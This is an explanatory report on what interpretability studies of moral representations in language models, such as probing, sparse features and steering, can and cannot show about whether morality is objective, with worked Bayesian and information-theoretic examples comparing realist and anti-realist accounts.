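# Can the Inside of a Language Model Tell Us Whether Morality Is Objective?

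## The rival accounts of morality and what can be read from a model

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that asks what moral judgments are and what, if anything, makes them true. It asks what wrongness is and leaves the question of which acts are wrong to ordinary ethics. Wrongness may be a feature that an act has whether or not anyone objects to it. It may instead depend on how people respond to the act or on what they would agree to, or the word may refer to nothing. Large language models, computer programs that learn from enormous quantities of human writing, have given metaethics a new kind of material to study. They answer many moral questions much as people do, and researchers can look at the internal activity that produces the answers.

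Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, gave 14 openly available models unfinished sentences such as "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally", each paired with a version that replaced the cruel act with a kinder one (here, comforting the child). They compared the probability that a model assigned to 14 approving next words, such as "acceptable" and "good", with the probability it assigned to 14 disapproving ones, such as "wrong" and "bad". The models showed a measurable preference for the better act in 57 to 80 of the 80 moral pairs, depending on the model and the wording. The researchers also found components that affect this preference. When they copied the output of those components from the run on the better act into the run on the worse one, the verdict on the worse act shifted. This suggests that these models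 internally distinguish cruelty from kindness and that their answers depend on that distinction.

The finding falls well short of showing that such a model has detected the wrongness of cruelty, which must therefore exist to be detected, or that the model has learned how people talk about cruelty and there was nothing else to learn. How far short it falls depends on what one takes wrongness to be and on what researchers measure when they look inside the model.

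### What makes the mocking wrong

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true and that nobody's attitudes make them true. Richard Joyce, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*, illustrates the idea with a diamond. The diamond consists of carbon whatever anyone thinks, and we could all be mistaken about that. Its value of $1,000 does depend on us, since it would be worth more if everyone thought it was. Realists think the wrongness of mocking the child is like the diamond's being made of carbon. Philosophers call such claims *stance-independent*, meaning that nothing anyone, actual or idealised, thinks or feels about the matter makes them true. Such claims can still depend on mental states. The mocking may be wrong because the child suffers, and suffering is a mental state, but it is not an opinion about whether mocking is wrong.

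Realists disagree about what sort of facts moral facts are. Naturalists think they are natural facts, or at least fit among the facts that science studies. *Against and For Ethical Naturalism* (Brogaard and Slote, 2022) sets out three claims of the best-known version, Cornell realism, before arguing against it: moral properties are natural kinds; they are identical with, or strictly depend on, functional properties that can be described without moral words; and those properties causally regulate how people use moral terms. A Cornell realist would say that the wrongness of cruelty has helped to shape how people talk about cruelty, and that the representation a language model learns from such talk may be an indirect effect of that wrongness.

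Non-naturalists think moral facts are a distinct kind of fact, separate from natural facts. G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that for any natural property, such as being pleasant, one can sensibly ask whether the things that have it are good. By contrast, nobody who understands the word "triangle" wonders whether triangles have three sides. He inferred that goodness is not a natural property. Naturalists reply that one can also sensibly wonder whether water is H2O, even though it is. A non-naturalist would say that no measurement of the child, the bystanders or the model could by itself establish that the mocking is wrong. They would also say that the model's mark is accurate if it falls on acts that really are wrong, however it came to fall there.

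On a response-dependent view, being wrong consists in drawing a certain response from certain people under certain conditions. What the view implies depends heavily on which response, people and conditions it specifies. Joyce illustrates some options with an imaginary person, Mary. A thing might be good if and only if she approves of it, if and only if she would approve of it in certain circumstances, or if and only if it merits her approval. As *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* points out, defenders rarely count every actual response. They usually privilege some, such as those of people who are fully informed and impartial. A response-dependence theorist would say that the mocking is wrong because suitably placed people would disapprove of it, and that the model has picked up some trace of such disapproval.

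Constructivists also tie moral truth to us, but through reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), they hold that if there are normative truths (truths about what one ought to do or has reason to do), they depend on what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions of choice. Christine Korsgaard says that realists think a procedure for answering moral questions is correct because it tracks truths that exist without it, whereas she thinks there are moral truths because there are correct procedures. Street (2010), in *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, finds the emphasis on procedure inadequate and appeals instead to a practical standpoint, on which a claim is true when it follows from the point of view of a creature that already values things. A constructivist would say that the mocking is wrong because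 no principle that permits it survives the right sort of reasoning, and that a model trained on centuries of people reasoning with one another might well have absorbed the result.

Expressivists hold that a moral judgment is fundamentally an attitude, such as disapproval or a plan, and they explain the meaning of moral words by appeal to such attitudes rather than moral facts. In A. J. Ayer's early, blunt version, saying "Stealing money is wrong" is roughly like saying "Stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval. Some later expressivists, called quasi-realists, start from the same view and try to justify talk of moral truth and knowledge. An expressivist would say that to call the mocking wrong is to take a stand against it, and that the model has learned the patterns in how people take such stands.

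Error theorists agree with realists that moral judgments aim to state facts, but they think these judgments never succeed, because no act has the property of being wrong, just as no animal is a unicorn. An error theorist can still accept many sentences that contain moral words. "Augustine believed that stealing pears was wrong" is true, just as it is true that the ancient Greeks believed unicorns lived in India. An error theorist would say that nothing is wrong, but that the model has an excellent grasp of what people call wrong.

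### Two senses of "realism"

Philosophers draw the line between moral realism and anti-realism in different places. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Realism* (2005, revised July 2026), Geoff Sayre-McCord uses a minimal definition, on which moral claims purport to report facts and at least some of them are true. Response-dependent views and many constructivist views can meet this definition. Sayre-McCord considers also requiring mind-independence but is wary of doing so, partly because the same requirement would rule out realism about psychology, and partly because it would automatically make response-dependent views anti-realist.

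Mark LeBar's *Response-Dependent Realism* defends a position on this border. LeBar distinguishes a Modest conception of realism, which requires only that moral judgments be capable of truth, from a Robust conception, which also requires independence from minds, stances and responses. Some response-dependence theorists consider themselves opponents of realism. LeBar argues that they are not opponents of realism on the Modest conception, and that they may be closer even to Robust realists than one might suppose. Constructivists also disagree about whether their view is a form of realism. Korsgaard calls hers "procedural realism", while John Rawls, who brought the word "constructivism" into moral theory in 1980, offered his as an alternative to both realism and anti-realism.

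From here on, this report uses "moral realism" in the strong sense, which includes stance-independence. Most people hope to learn from the inside of a model whether it points to something that would be true whatever anyone felt about it, and a definition that counts Moore, Korsgaard and LeBar all as realists is too broad to frame that question. LeBar might fairly object to losing the label, but the definition doesn't change the substance of his view.

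Strong realism differs from the claim that one morality holds for everyone. As Joyce observes, someone could believe that different castes have different duties as a fact about the universe, which would be a fully stance-independent form of relativism. Someone else could believe that the reactions of a single ideal judge settle right and wrong for all people at all times, which would make morality universal but dependent on a stance. So even if every person and every model agreed that cruelty is wrong, their agreement would not automatically support realism.

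### How a language model is trained

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple connected units that engineers call neurons by loose analogy with the brain. Each connection has an adjustable strength, or weight. A training algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, useful patterns form through this process instead of being written in by hand.

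In pretraining, the mistakes are bad predictions of text. The model is given part of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The algorithm shifts the weights to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a base model, which is good at continuing whatever text it is given. In post-training, developers make the base model more like an assistant by training it on examples of good answers, and then rewarding answers that human raters prefer or that pass an automatic check.

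The Allen Institute for AI published every stage of its Olmo 3 family of models, which gives an idea of how much training happens at each stage. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of more carefully chosen material and another 50 or 100 billion to help the model handle long documents. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts about 45 billion tokens of post-training, less than a hundredth of the pretraining figure.

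Either pretraining or post-training could put a moral pattern into a model. Pretraining text is full of people blaming, praising and making excuses, and post-training adds the developers' own idea of a decent answer. Base models are therefore somewhat cleaner evidence, because no one has yet rewarded them for sounding good. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, studied only base models and could still tell moral sentences from neutral ones by the models' internal activity. But the line between base and post-trained models is not perfectly sharp. The developers of Olmo 3 deliberately mixed instructions and worked reasoning into the second stage of training its base model, so a base model may already have been trained on some of the kinds of material used in post-training.

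### Directions, probes, sparse features and steering

As a model processes a sentence, each layer produces a list of numbers, called an internal activation, for each token. Activations change with every text, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed once training ends. OLMo-2 1B, a small model that Reblitz-Richardson examined, has 16 layers, and each list has 2,048 numbers.

One can treat such a list as a point in a space with 2,048 dimensions and ask whether cruel acts and kind acts fall in different regions. To do this, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, separately average the activations for one group of descriptions and for a contrasting group, subtract one average from the other, and rescale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, *v*. To score a new text with activation *h*, they compute the projection *v · h* by multiplying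 the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products.

A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose descriptions of cruel acts have an average activation of (5, 2) and descriptions of kind acts an average of (2, −2). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction is (0.6, 0.8). Suppose a new sentence, about someone mocking a crying child, produces the activation (4, 1). Its projection is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.2. The cruel average projects to 4.6 and the kind average to −0.4. The midpoint is 2.1, so the new sentence falls on the cruel side. When people say that a model "marks" an act as wrong, their only evidence is often a score like this.

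A probe is a simple classifier that learns to read a property from a model's activations. Each of Reblitz-Richardson's probes multiplies the 2,048 activations by learned weights, adds the results and a constant, and classifies the sentence as having the property if the total is high enough. The weights define a direction in the space of activations. Each probe had only 64 sentences from which to fit 2,049 adjustable numbers. That can be enough to classify sentences correctly without determining the direction reliably, so Reblitz-Richardson retrained the probes on resampled data to measure how much the direction varied. The probes separate sentences with moral content from neutral ones, and a probe can do that very well without distinguishing whether the child was mocked or comforted.

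Sparse features come from a different approach, which does not start with a concept that the researcher has chosen. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large learned set:

*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*

Each *d* is a fixed vector, called a feature, *b* is a constant, and nearly all the weights *f* are zero for any given text. Researchers usually name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most. Yu and colleagues searched 50,000 web documents for such passages, had GPT-5.1 describe what they had in common, and had people check the descriptions. There is still some reason to distrust these names. Liga and colleagues tested 14 sets of features on their pairs, and in the median case the features captured only about 4 per cent of the difference in activations between the better act and the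 worse one.

A researcher can also steer the model by adding a multiple of a direction to the activation while the model is running, then see how the output changes. In the invented example, adding −3 times the direction moves (4, 1) to (2.2, −1.4), and the projection drops from 3.2 to 0.2. If the output is then more favorable to the mocking, the direction has some causal effect on the verdict. Yu and colleagues found that steering real models, along directions like these or along sparse features, predictably shifted their moral outputs.

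Intervention matters because a probe can find information that the model never uses. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about decoding in general, and Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, turns it into four conditions. An internal state represents a feature if it carries information about that feature, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables behaviour that deals reliably with the feature, and the state plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink available where it was printed. The map represents only the streets, because its owner uses only the information about the streets to get around. Similarly, a *moral representation* is a pattern in a model's internal activity that carries information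 about moral matters and that the model can use.

### What a moral representation might be about

Suppose a model has such a pattern and the pattern responds to the mocking. It could represent ordinary features of the act, such as the child's distress and someone's enjoyment of it. It could represent the fact that people condemn this sort of thing. Or it could represent the act's wrongness.

In the text that models learn from, these mostly occur together. Cruel acts hurt, people condemn them and, unless the error theorists are right, they are wrong. A pattern that rises with one of these therefore rises with the others. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, connect this kind of difficulty with Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. A horse seen in bad light can set off the brain state that dogs normally set off, so why does that state represent dogs rather than dogs-or-horses-in-bad-light?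 Correlation cannot settle this, because the state correlates with both. Landau and Keren think one must also look at the state's function and at how the rest of the system uses it.

In practice, features that seem to represent morality can mostly be responding to a word. This was true of 91 features that Liga and colleagues found in a small Llama model. The features separated moral prompts from neutral ones, with an average activation of 0.150 on the moral prompts. When the researchers changed the last word of those prompts from "morally" to "typically", the average fell to 0.007. When they put "morally" at the end of the neutral prompts, the average there rose from 0.001 to 0.096.

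Good controls can account for cue words, and better-chosen cases can separate ordinary features from judgments. Researchers can test acts that hurt but that a community condones, or harmless acts that it condemns, and see whether the pattern follows the harm or the community's judgment. Separating people's judgments from moral status is much harder, because it requires acts that people misjudge, and somebody has to say which acts those are. Experimental labels themselves come from people. Liga and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four of five annotators chose the intended version as the better one. This is sensible practice, but a probe fitted to labels like these learns what annotators think.

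The rival accounts disagree about how many candidates there are for what the pattern is about. To a naturalist, moral status may be some complicated ordinary feature, as water is H2O, so a pattern that tracks suffering and malice could still be tracking wrongness. To a response-dependence theorist, moral status is a fact about responses, though only the privileged ones. An error theorist denies that there is any moral status for the pattern to track. We therefore cannot first establish neutrally what the pattern is about and then use the answer to choose between the accounts, because the answer already depends on which account we accept.

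*Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that the internal states of a language model have only one standard of correctness, which is how well they help to model the training data. By that standard, the mark on the mocking is correct if it helps to predict what people write, regardless of moral truth. This seems to favour judgments, but the same paper allows that building a model of the world may be the most efficient way to learn the data. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* gives an example, in which Li and colleagues trained a network only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network developed an internal representation of the board, presumably because the board determines which moves are legal, and when the researchers altered that representation, the network's behaviour changed. Everyone knows what underlies the moves in Othello, but people disagree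 about whether anything underlies human moral talk in the same way, and if so, whether it consists of facts about acts or facts about us.

*Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems* (Frank and Klincewicz, 2016) describes two machines that people might hope to build. The first is a "moral microscope", which would detect moral properties that people are not sensitive enough to notice. A realist can hope for such a machine, though people could check its readings only against their own considered moral views. An anti-realist would consider that hope misguided from the start. The second machine would simulate human moral judgment, including its flaws. It is compatible with every metaethical position, because it copies human psychology whether or not that psychology tracks moral properties. A model trained to predict human text appears to be the second kind of machine. Its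 internals would favour one account of morality only if they contained something that copying human judgment does not explain and that this account gives more reason to expect than its rivals do.

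## What each account predicts about a model trained on human text

A finding supports realism against a rival to the extent that the finding is more probable if realism is true than if the rival is. The *likelihood ratio* measures this:

P(E | realism) / P(E | rival)

E is the finding, and P(E | realism) is the probability of E if realism is true. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of realism against the rival after the finding equal the odds beforehand multiplied by P(E | realism) / P(E | rival). If a pattern in a model has a probability of 0.6 on realism and 0.2 on the rival, this ratio is 3, and someone who started with even odds should now think realism three times as probable as the rival. If both probabilities are 0.9, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. Correctly predicting that language models would distinguish cruelty from kindness therefore doesn't support realism if everyone else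 predicted it too.

### Why a bare thesis predicts nothing

Realism does not imply that anyone can find out which moral claims are true. As Joyce points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we could all be mistaken about facts that do not depend on our mental activity. If moral facts of this kind existed but had no influence on what people believe, people would write the same things as they would without them, and a model trained on their writing would turn out the same.

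To get a prediction from realism, one has to add an assumption about how people come to their moral views. Call it "access" when people have some reliable way of finding out the moral facts. Then:

P(E | realism) = P(E | realism, access) × P(access | realism) + P(E | realism, no access) × P(no access | realism)

Let E be the claim that distant societies have come to hold similar moral views, and suppose E has probability 0.8 with access and 0.3 without. A realist who is 90 per cent confident of access then assigns E a probability of 0.75, and one who is 20 per cent confident assigns it 0.40. An anti-realist might assign 0.6, on the grounds that trade and common problems push societies towards similar rules anyway. Compared with that anti-realist's view, E favours the confident realist's (a ratio of 1.25) and counts against the doubtful realist's (about 0.67), although both realists hold the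 same thesis about morality.

Philosophers have debated a real case of this kind. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Michael Huemer argues that values have become more liberal over human history because liberalism is objectively correct. He has to assume that people can recognise moral truths, at least dimly. Anti-realists can answer that the reforms were not independent of one another, because slavery was often a racist practice, so campaigns against slavery and racism overlapped, and because societies copied, persuaded and coerced one another. Philosophers are similarly divided over the evolution of morality. Sinclair's *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology* describes optimists, who think an evolutionary account vindicates morality, and pessimists, who think such an account undermines it.

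Moral disagreement between AI systems and people is no more decisive than agreement. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, imagines future AI systems with their own ethics that agree with people on very few moral statements. Some moral claims could still be true for everyone, because either side could be badly mistaken.

Once the accounts are joined to assumptions that their defenders might reasonably make, they do support expectations about a language model.

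| Account | Added assumption | What to expect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalist realism | Suffering, malice and similar features make acts wrong and also shape what people write | A pattern that follows those features, even where people overlook them |
| Non-naturalist realism | People can recognise moral truths by careful reflection | A pattern that follows considered judgments more closely than hasty ones |
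| Response-dependence (actual responses) | People report their reactions fairly accurately | A pattern that follows prevailing reactions |
| Response-dependence (idealised responses) | Better-informed and more impartial people come closer to the ideal | A pattern that follows considered judgments more closely than hasty ones |
| Constructivism | People argue with one another and write down their reasons | A pattern that follows principles which survive argument |
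| Expressivism | People's attitudes respond to features of acts and to other people's attitudes | A pattern that follows approval and disapproval |
| Error theory | Upbringing, evolution and the need to cooperate produce moral beliefs | A pattern that follows what people call wrong |

Under every account in the table, we should expect a model to separate mocking a crying child from comforting one. Liga and colleagues found such a separation, so their result has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for any pair of accounts. The rows differ only over cases where harm, quick reactions and considered judgment favor different verdicts. Even those differences are weak, because someone who holds any of the accounts can accept most of the assumptions in the middle column. An expressivist can believe that reflection changes attitudes in a regular direction, and an error theorist can believe that moral beliefs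 respond closely to suffering.

### From moral facts to a model's activations

There is a more general reason to expect ratios near 1. On the simplest realist picture, moral facts influence how people respond to acts, people write down their responses, and a training algorithm fits a model to the writing:

moral facts (M) → human responses (R) → text (T) → model (A)

"Responses" here covers everything that people feel and judge about moral matters. If the chain has no other path, the responses *screen off* the facts from the model. Once we know the responses, learning the facts as well would not change what we expect to find in the model:

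P(A | R, M) = P(A | R)

A newspaper that prints yesterday's temperature from a thermometer is in the same position. Readers can learn the temperature from the newspaper, but someone who has already read the thermometer learns nothing more from it.

The data-processing inequality states the resulting limit. In words, processing a signal cannot add information about the signal's source. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, give the standard form: if X affects Z only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). The quantity I(X;Y), called mutual information, is the average amount by which learning Y reduces one's uncertainty about X. Its usual unit is the bit, and one bit settles a yes-or-no question whose answers were equally likely. For the moral chain, the inequality gives:

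I(M;A) ≤ I(M;T) ≤ I(M;R)

An example with invented numbers illustrates the loss at each step. Suppose half of a large set of acts are wrong, and human verdicts match the acts' true status 80 per cent of the time, with errors equally likely in both directions. The verdicts then carry about 0.28 bits of information per act. If one in ten verdicts in the text is a random misreport, the text matches the true status in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 per cent of cases and carries about 0.17 bits. If the model then misreads the text one time in twenty, the match drops to about 72 per cent and the information to 0.14 bits. A better training method could reduce the model's own errors, but it could not recover what people failed to notice or write down.

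R stands for all human responses taken together, so the inequality allows a model to be right more often than any particular person. People make different mistakes, and a model that pools their judgments can cancel out some of those mistakes.

The argument also applies to the choice between metaethical accounts, because they disagree about what starts the chain. A realist thinks it starts with independent moral facts. A response-dependence theorist thinks that people's responses, or the responses they would have under better conditions, make the moral facts what they are. An error theorist thinks there are no moral facts. All three can agree about how responses get into text and how text shapes a model. So if we knew the human responses completely, all three should assign the same probability to any further finding about the model, and the likelihood ratio between any two of the accounts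 would be 1.

### Paths that the simple chain leaves out

That conclusion assumes that moral facts can affect the model only through people's moral responses. This is doubtful, because people also write about harm, welfare and cooperation without passing judgment. Training text includes medical records, famine statistics and descriptions of how villages share water. If a factory poisons a town's wells and nobody connects the illness with the factory, nobody will blame the owner. But health records and chemical reports could together show the connection, and a model trained on both might represent the factory's waste as harmful even though no one had condemned it.

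For naturalists, this is a second way for moral facts to influence the model. In *Naturalizing Moral Naturalism*, Isserow (2023) describes naturalist realists as seeing ethics as continuous with the empirical sciences and moral facts as open to empirical investigation. If wrongness consists partly in doing a certain kind of harm, then reports of that harm describe part of what makes acts wrong. A model trained on those reports could in principle carry more information about wrongness than all our moral responses do.

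This path loses information too. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) applies the data-processing inequality to show that a model that sees only a written description of a record cannot recover what the description left out. People also tend to write about the harms they already care about, so their moral responses affect even the parts of the text that look neutral.

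More importantly, other accounts can appeal to harm too. Everyone agrees that poisoned wells make people ill and that a model can learn this. An idealised-response theorist will say that informed people would disapprove of the factory *because* of the illness. Non-naturalists usually accept that an act's moral status depends strictly on its ordinary features, so anyone who knows which features count can infer the status from them. Finding that a model tracks unnoticed harm would show that the simple chain is incomplete, but it would support naturalism only for someone who already had reason to think that wrongness consists of things like harm. This raises Gilbert Harman's challenge about whether wrongness explains anything that the harm does not.

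The screening-off argument also assumes that we know the human responses, but we know only the small part that psychologists have measured by surveying some people about some acts. Call this part S. Even if the model adds nothing to R, it may add a good deal to S, because it learned from far more writing than any researcher could read.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the classical inequality can mislead in such situations. The inequality assumes observers with unlimited computing power, who already have access to everything the data implies. The paper's example is AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games at a superhuman level from the rules alone. The rules determine which moves are good, so by the classical measure training added almost no information, yet no one could have found the strategies just by reading the rules. Zenil and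 colleagues reach the compatible conclusion that the inequality limits how much information is available, but different methods can make different parts of it accessible to an observer with finite resources. Work that Yu and colleagues review suggests that training on text can produce abstractions of moral concerns without labelled examples.

So a model might help us find regularities in human moral response that nobody had noticed. There are two reasons to check any such regularity against people before believing it. The first is that writing is an incomplete record of what its authors meant. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, divide the uncertainty that remains when one has only a speaker's words:

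H(meaning | words) = H(meaning | words, context) + I(meaning; context | words)

H measures uncertainty. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that would remain for a listener who was present, and the second is the uncertainty that the situation would have resolved. For example, "He did what he had to" may express approval, an excuse or contempt. Cheng and Cotterell prove that this uncertainty limits how reliably anyone can recover a speaker's meaning from any representation of the words alone, however much text was used to produce it. Human judges' ratings in post-training can add information that the text lacks, but those ratings are also human responses.

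The other reason is that models' moral responses differ from people's. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave many models a questionnaire based on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into a few basic kinds. The models differed from one another and from a nationally representative sample of people, and the differences grew as the models became more capable. A pattern that appears in a model but in no survey could be an undiscovered human response, or the training process could have introduced it. Even if the pattern is human, it is a fact about human responses, and it bears on metaethics only if one of the accounts gave us more reason to expect it than the others did.

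### A worked example with three hypotheses

Suppose a model trained on human text rejects a moral view that most people hold. People later learn more about the matter, come to agree with the model, and regard their earlier view as a mistake. We can call this a corrected human error, though strictly the term should describe only what people come to believe. Calling their earlier view a real error would assume that the majority can be wrong, which is part of what is in dispute.

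Realism, combined with the assumption that reflection tends to bring people closer to the moral facts, implies that the majority can be wrong and can find this out. On an actual-response view, people's current reactions settle what is wrong, so there is little for the majority to be mistaken about. On an idealised-response view, the majority can be wrong about how they would react if they were better informed. To show how the calculation works, we assign a corrected error a probability of 0.3 under the first and third hypotheses and 0.05 under the second, though nobody has measured these values.

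| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of a corrected error | Prior × probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | 1/3 | 0.30 | 0.100 | 0.46 |
| Actual-response view | 1/3 | 0.05 | 0.017 | 0.08 |
| Idealised-response view | 1/3 | 0.30 | 0.100 | 0.46 |

The last column divides each product by the sum of all three, about 0.217. Realism rises from 0.33 to 0.46, so in one sense the model has provided evidence for realism. But this evidence doesn't favour realism over the idealised-response view, since both have risen only because the actual-response view has fallen.

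The gain therefore depends on how probable one thought the actual-response view was beforehand. Few response-dependence theorists count every actual response, so a prior of one third is generous. If that view instead starts at 0.02 and the other two accounts at 0.49 each, the same evidence raises the probability of realism from 0.49 to just under 0.50.

If the model never corrects a human error, the stipulated probabilities of that failure under the three accounts are 0.7, 0.95 and 0.7. With equal priors, the posteriors are about 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30. Failure would therefore favour the actual-response view, but less strongly than success would count against it.

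A corrected error can also support realism less than it supports the idealised-response view. Suppose a realist thinks there is only an even chance that reflection leads people towards the moral facts, and puts the probability of a corrected error at 0.05 if it does not. The probability of a corrected error under realism then drops to 0.175, the average of 0.3 and 0.05, and the posteriors become about 0.33, 0.10 and 0.57. The corrected error now favours the idealised-response view. Realists who stress how badly everyone could be mistaken about morality get less support from a corrected error, since they have less reason to expect that people will discover their mistakes.

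### Whether acts are wrong because we would disapprove

If a realist does trust reflection, their predictions are hard to distinguish from those of the idealised-response view. In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Miller's *Euthyphro Dilemma* shows how the same question arises for response-dependent accounts. Each of them rests on an equivalence, such as "An act is wrong if and only if fully informed, impartial people would disapprove of it," which a realist can also accept. On what Miller calls the detectivist reading, such people would disapprove because the act is wrong and they are well placed to notice. On the projectivist reading, which most response-dependence theorists intend, the act is wrong because such people would disapprove. *Response Dependence* adds that both readings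 remain open even if the two sides of the equivalence match in every possible case.

A rough comparison is an umpire who never makes a mistake. A complete list of pitches and calls wouldn't show whether her calls report which pitches are strikes or make them strikes. In baseball we can check the rulebook and measure the strike zone, but the two sides in ethics have no agreed way to do the same. If they agree on the moral status of every act and on how ideal people would respond, they should also agree on how real people's responses approximate the ideal ones, on what people write, and on what a model learns from that writing. Every observation of a model would then be equally probable on both views.

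The arguments that bear on the order are philosophical. Miller discusses an objection to the theory that God's commands make acts right or wrong. If God has reasons for a command, such as that an act is cruel or loving, those reasons seem to make the act right or wrong, and the command seems to add nothing. The same objection applies to ideal observers. If they would disapprove of mocking the child because the child suffers, the suffering seems to be enough to make it wrong. A defender can reply, as Miller suggests for the theory about God, that reasons often conflict and that the observers' response is needed to settle what they jointly require. A researcher could find both the suffering and the disapproval represented in a model without learning which of these arguments is better.

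Evidence about models could bear on how to describe the ideal agents. Miller reports a dilemma that Russ Shafer-Landau raised for constructivists. If the description of these agents includes moral standards, those standards exist before the agents respond, and the account has assumed what it set out to explain. If it includes none, the agents might endorse principles that clash with our deepest moral commitments. Suppose a theorist defines wrongness by the responses of agents who are simply informed, consistent and impartial, and models with more of those qualities turn out to approve of cruelty more often. The theorist would have to accept that cruelty may be permissible or revise the definition, while a realist could say that the models were wrong. Such a finding would count against one version of the idealised-response view. A defender could adopt a richer description of the ideal, but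 that would again raise the question of whether moral standards come before the agents' responses.

### Probabilities for truths that could not be otherwise

There is a technical difficulty in all of this. Many philosophers hold that basic moral truths are necessary. If cruelty for amusement is wrong, it could not have been permissible, just as 7 could not have been an even number. But a likelihood ratio that tests a moral truth needs the probability of the evidence on the supposition that the truth is false:

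P(E | not-M) = P(E and not-M) / P(not-M)

If M is necessary and we give it a probability of 1, the denominator is zero and the expression is undefined. Mutual information doesn't help either, because we have no uncertainty about M to reduce.

Counterfactuals don't help either. Suppose we ask whether the model would still mark cruelty as wrong if cruelty were not wrong. On the standard treatment, as Miller notes in discussing divine commands, a conditional with an impossible "if" clause is trivially true. The conditional is therefore true whether we say the model would still mark cruelty as wrong or say it would not.

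The calculation about moral status and human verdicts avoided the problem because it used acts chosen from a large set. Even if the principles of ethics could not be different, some acts are wrong and others are not, so we can ask how much information a model's activations carry about which acts are wrong. This approach does not help us choose between realism and its rivals, because a metaethical thesis does not hold for some acts and fail for others, and it too is presumably necessary if true.

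For that choice, the probabilities have to express the uncertainty of someone who does not know the answer. The millionth digit of pi could not have been different, but a person who has not looked it up can reasonably give each possible digit a probability of one in ten, and can treat a calculator's display as evidence. Similarly, someone can be unsure whether realism is true and ask what they would expect to find in a model in either case. But we know how calculators work and how often they fail, and we have no comparable record of metaethical theories that turned out true or false. The figures in the worked example can therefore only express someone's judgment about what the theories make likely, and careful people may judge differently.

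### Scientist AI and the question of convergence

Michele Campolo has proposed an experiment that would not rely on human opinion. It uses a "Scientist AI", an artificial researcher that forms accurate models of the world by the scientific method and need not share human emotions or biases. The AI would observe conscious beings for some time, in the physical world or a good simulation, and researchers would then inspect its internal states. If they found something roughly equivalent to "pain is bad" or "well-being is intrinsically valuable", that would be evidence that people can know moral facts in the way they know scientific ones, which would support naturalism. If they found nothing like this, or at most a summary of what people prefer, naturalism would become less credible. Researchers could change the design and repeat the test, which they can't do with human history.

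This is the right kind of proposal in terms of likelihood ratios, because it tries to remove the cause that all the accounts share. No language model trained on ordinary text could be used for this, because it would have read "pain is bad" in many forms. Even a Scientist AI would have to observe beings who condemn and praise one another, and model that behaviour to predict it.

The internal states would also need to be translated, since they would not come labelled in English. A state that rises with pain and helps to predict what animals do might mean "pain is bad" or merely "animals avoid pain", and the second seems to be enough for prediction. It is also unclear whether naturalists should expect a separate moral statement at all. Some naturalists think that badness just *is* suffering. On their view, a system with an accurate model of suffering already has an accurate model of badness,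 whether or not it has any state that we would translate with a moral word, so they could accept a negative result without giving up their view. The experiment would mainly test forms of naturalism on which a curious and unbiased learner should reach explicitly evaluative conclusions.

In *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?*, Tyler John is much more sceptical that evidence could bear on realism. John considers the "external" question, whether there is a real truth about morality, intractable and of no practical consequence. The "internal" question is a psychological one about which values people would accept after considering many arguments and revising their views in ways they endorsed. John breaks it into hypotheses that evidence could support or undermine: that arguments can lead people to radically different moral views that they are satisfied with, that some series of arguments would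 lead everyone to the same views, and that there is only one such series.

John argues that whether morality is objective and whether everyone would converge after reflection are independent questions, since people can agree on one and not the other. An anti-realist who follows Kant and a naturalist realist might both expect convergence. An anti-realist who follows Hume and a non-naturalist realist might both expect lasting disagreement. John also complains that realists who rely on convergence never say which process they expect to lead to it.

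The complaint is fair, and the pairs confirm that a bare thesis predicts nothing. But evidence about convergence can still be relevant to realism. The pairs show only that all four combinations of views are possible, and relevance depends on how probable each combination is. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 0.35 to realism with convergence, 0.15 to realism without it, 0.15 to anti-realism with convergence and 0.35 to anti-realism without it. Their probability for realism starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.7 if they learn that people do converge. If they had instead given each combination 0.25, their probability for realism would start at 0.5 and stay there.

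John would need the even split, or something close to it, to show that no evidence could bear on the external question. A realist like Huemer, who thinks that people can recognise moral truths, has reason to reject that split. But an idealised-response theorist may expect convergence just as strongly as such a realist does, and John is right that finding convergence would not help us decide between those two views.

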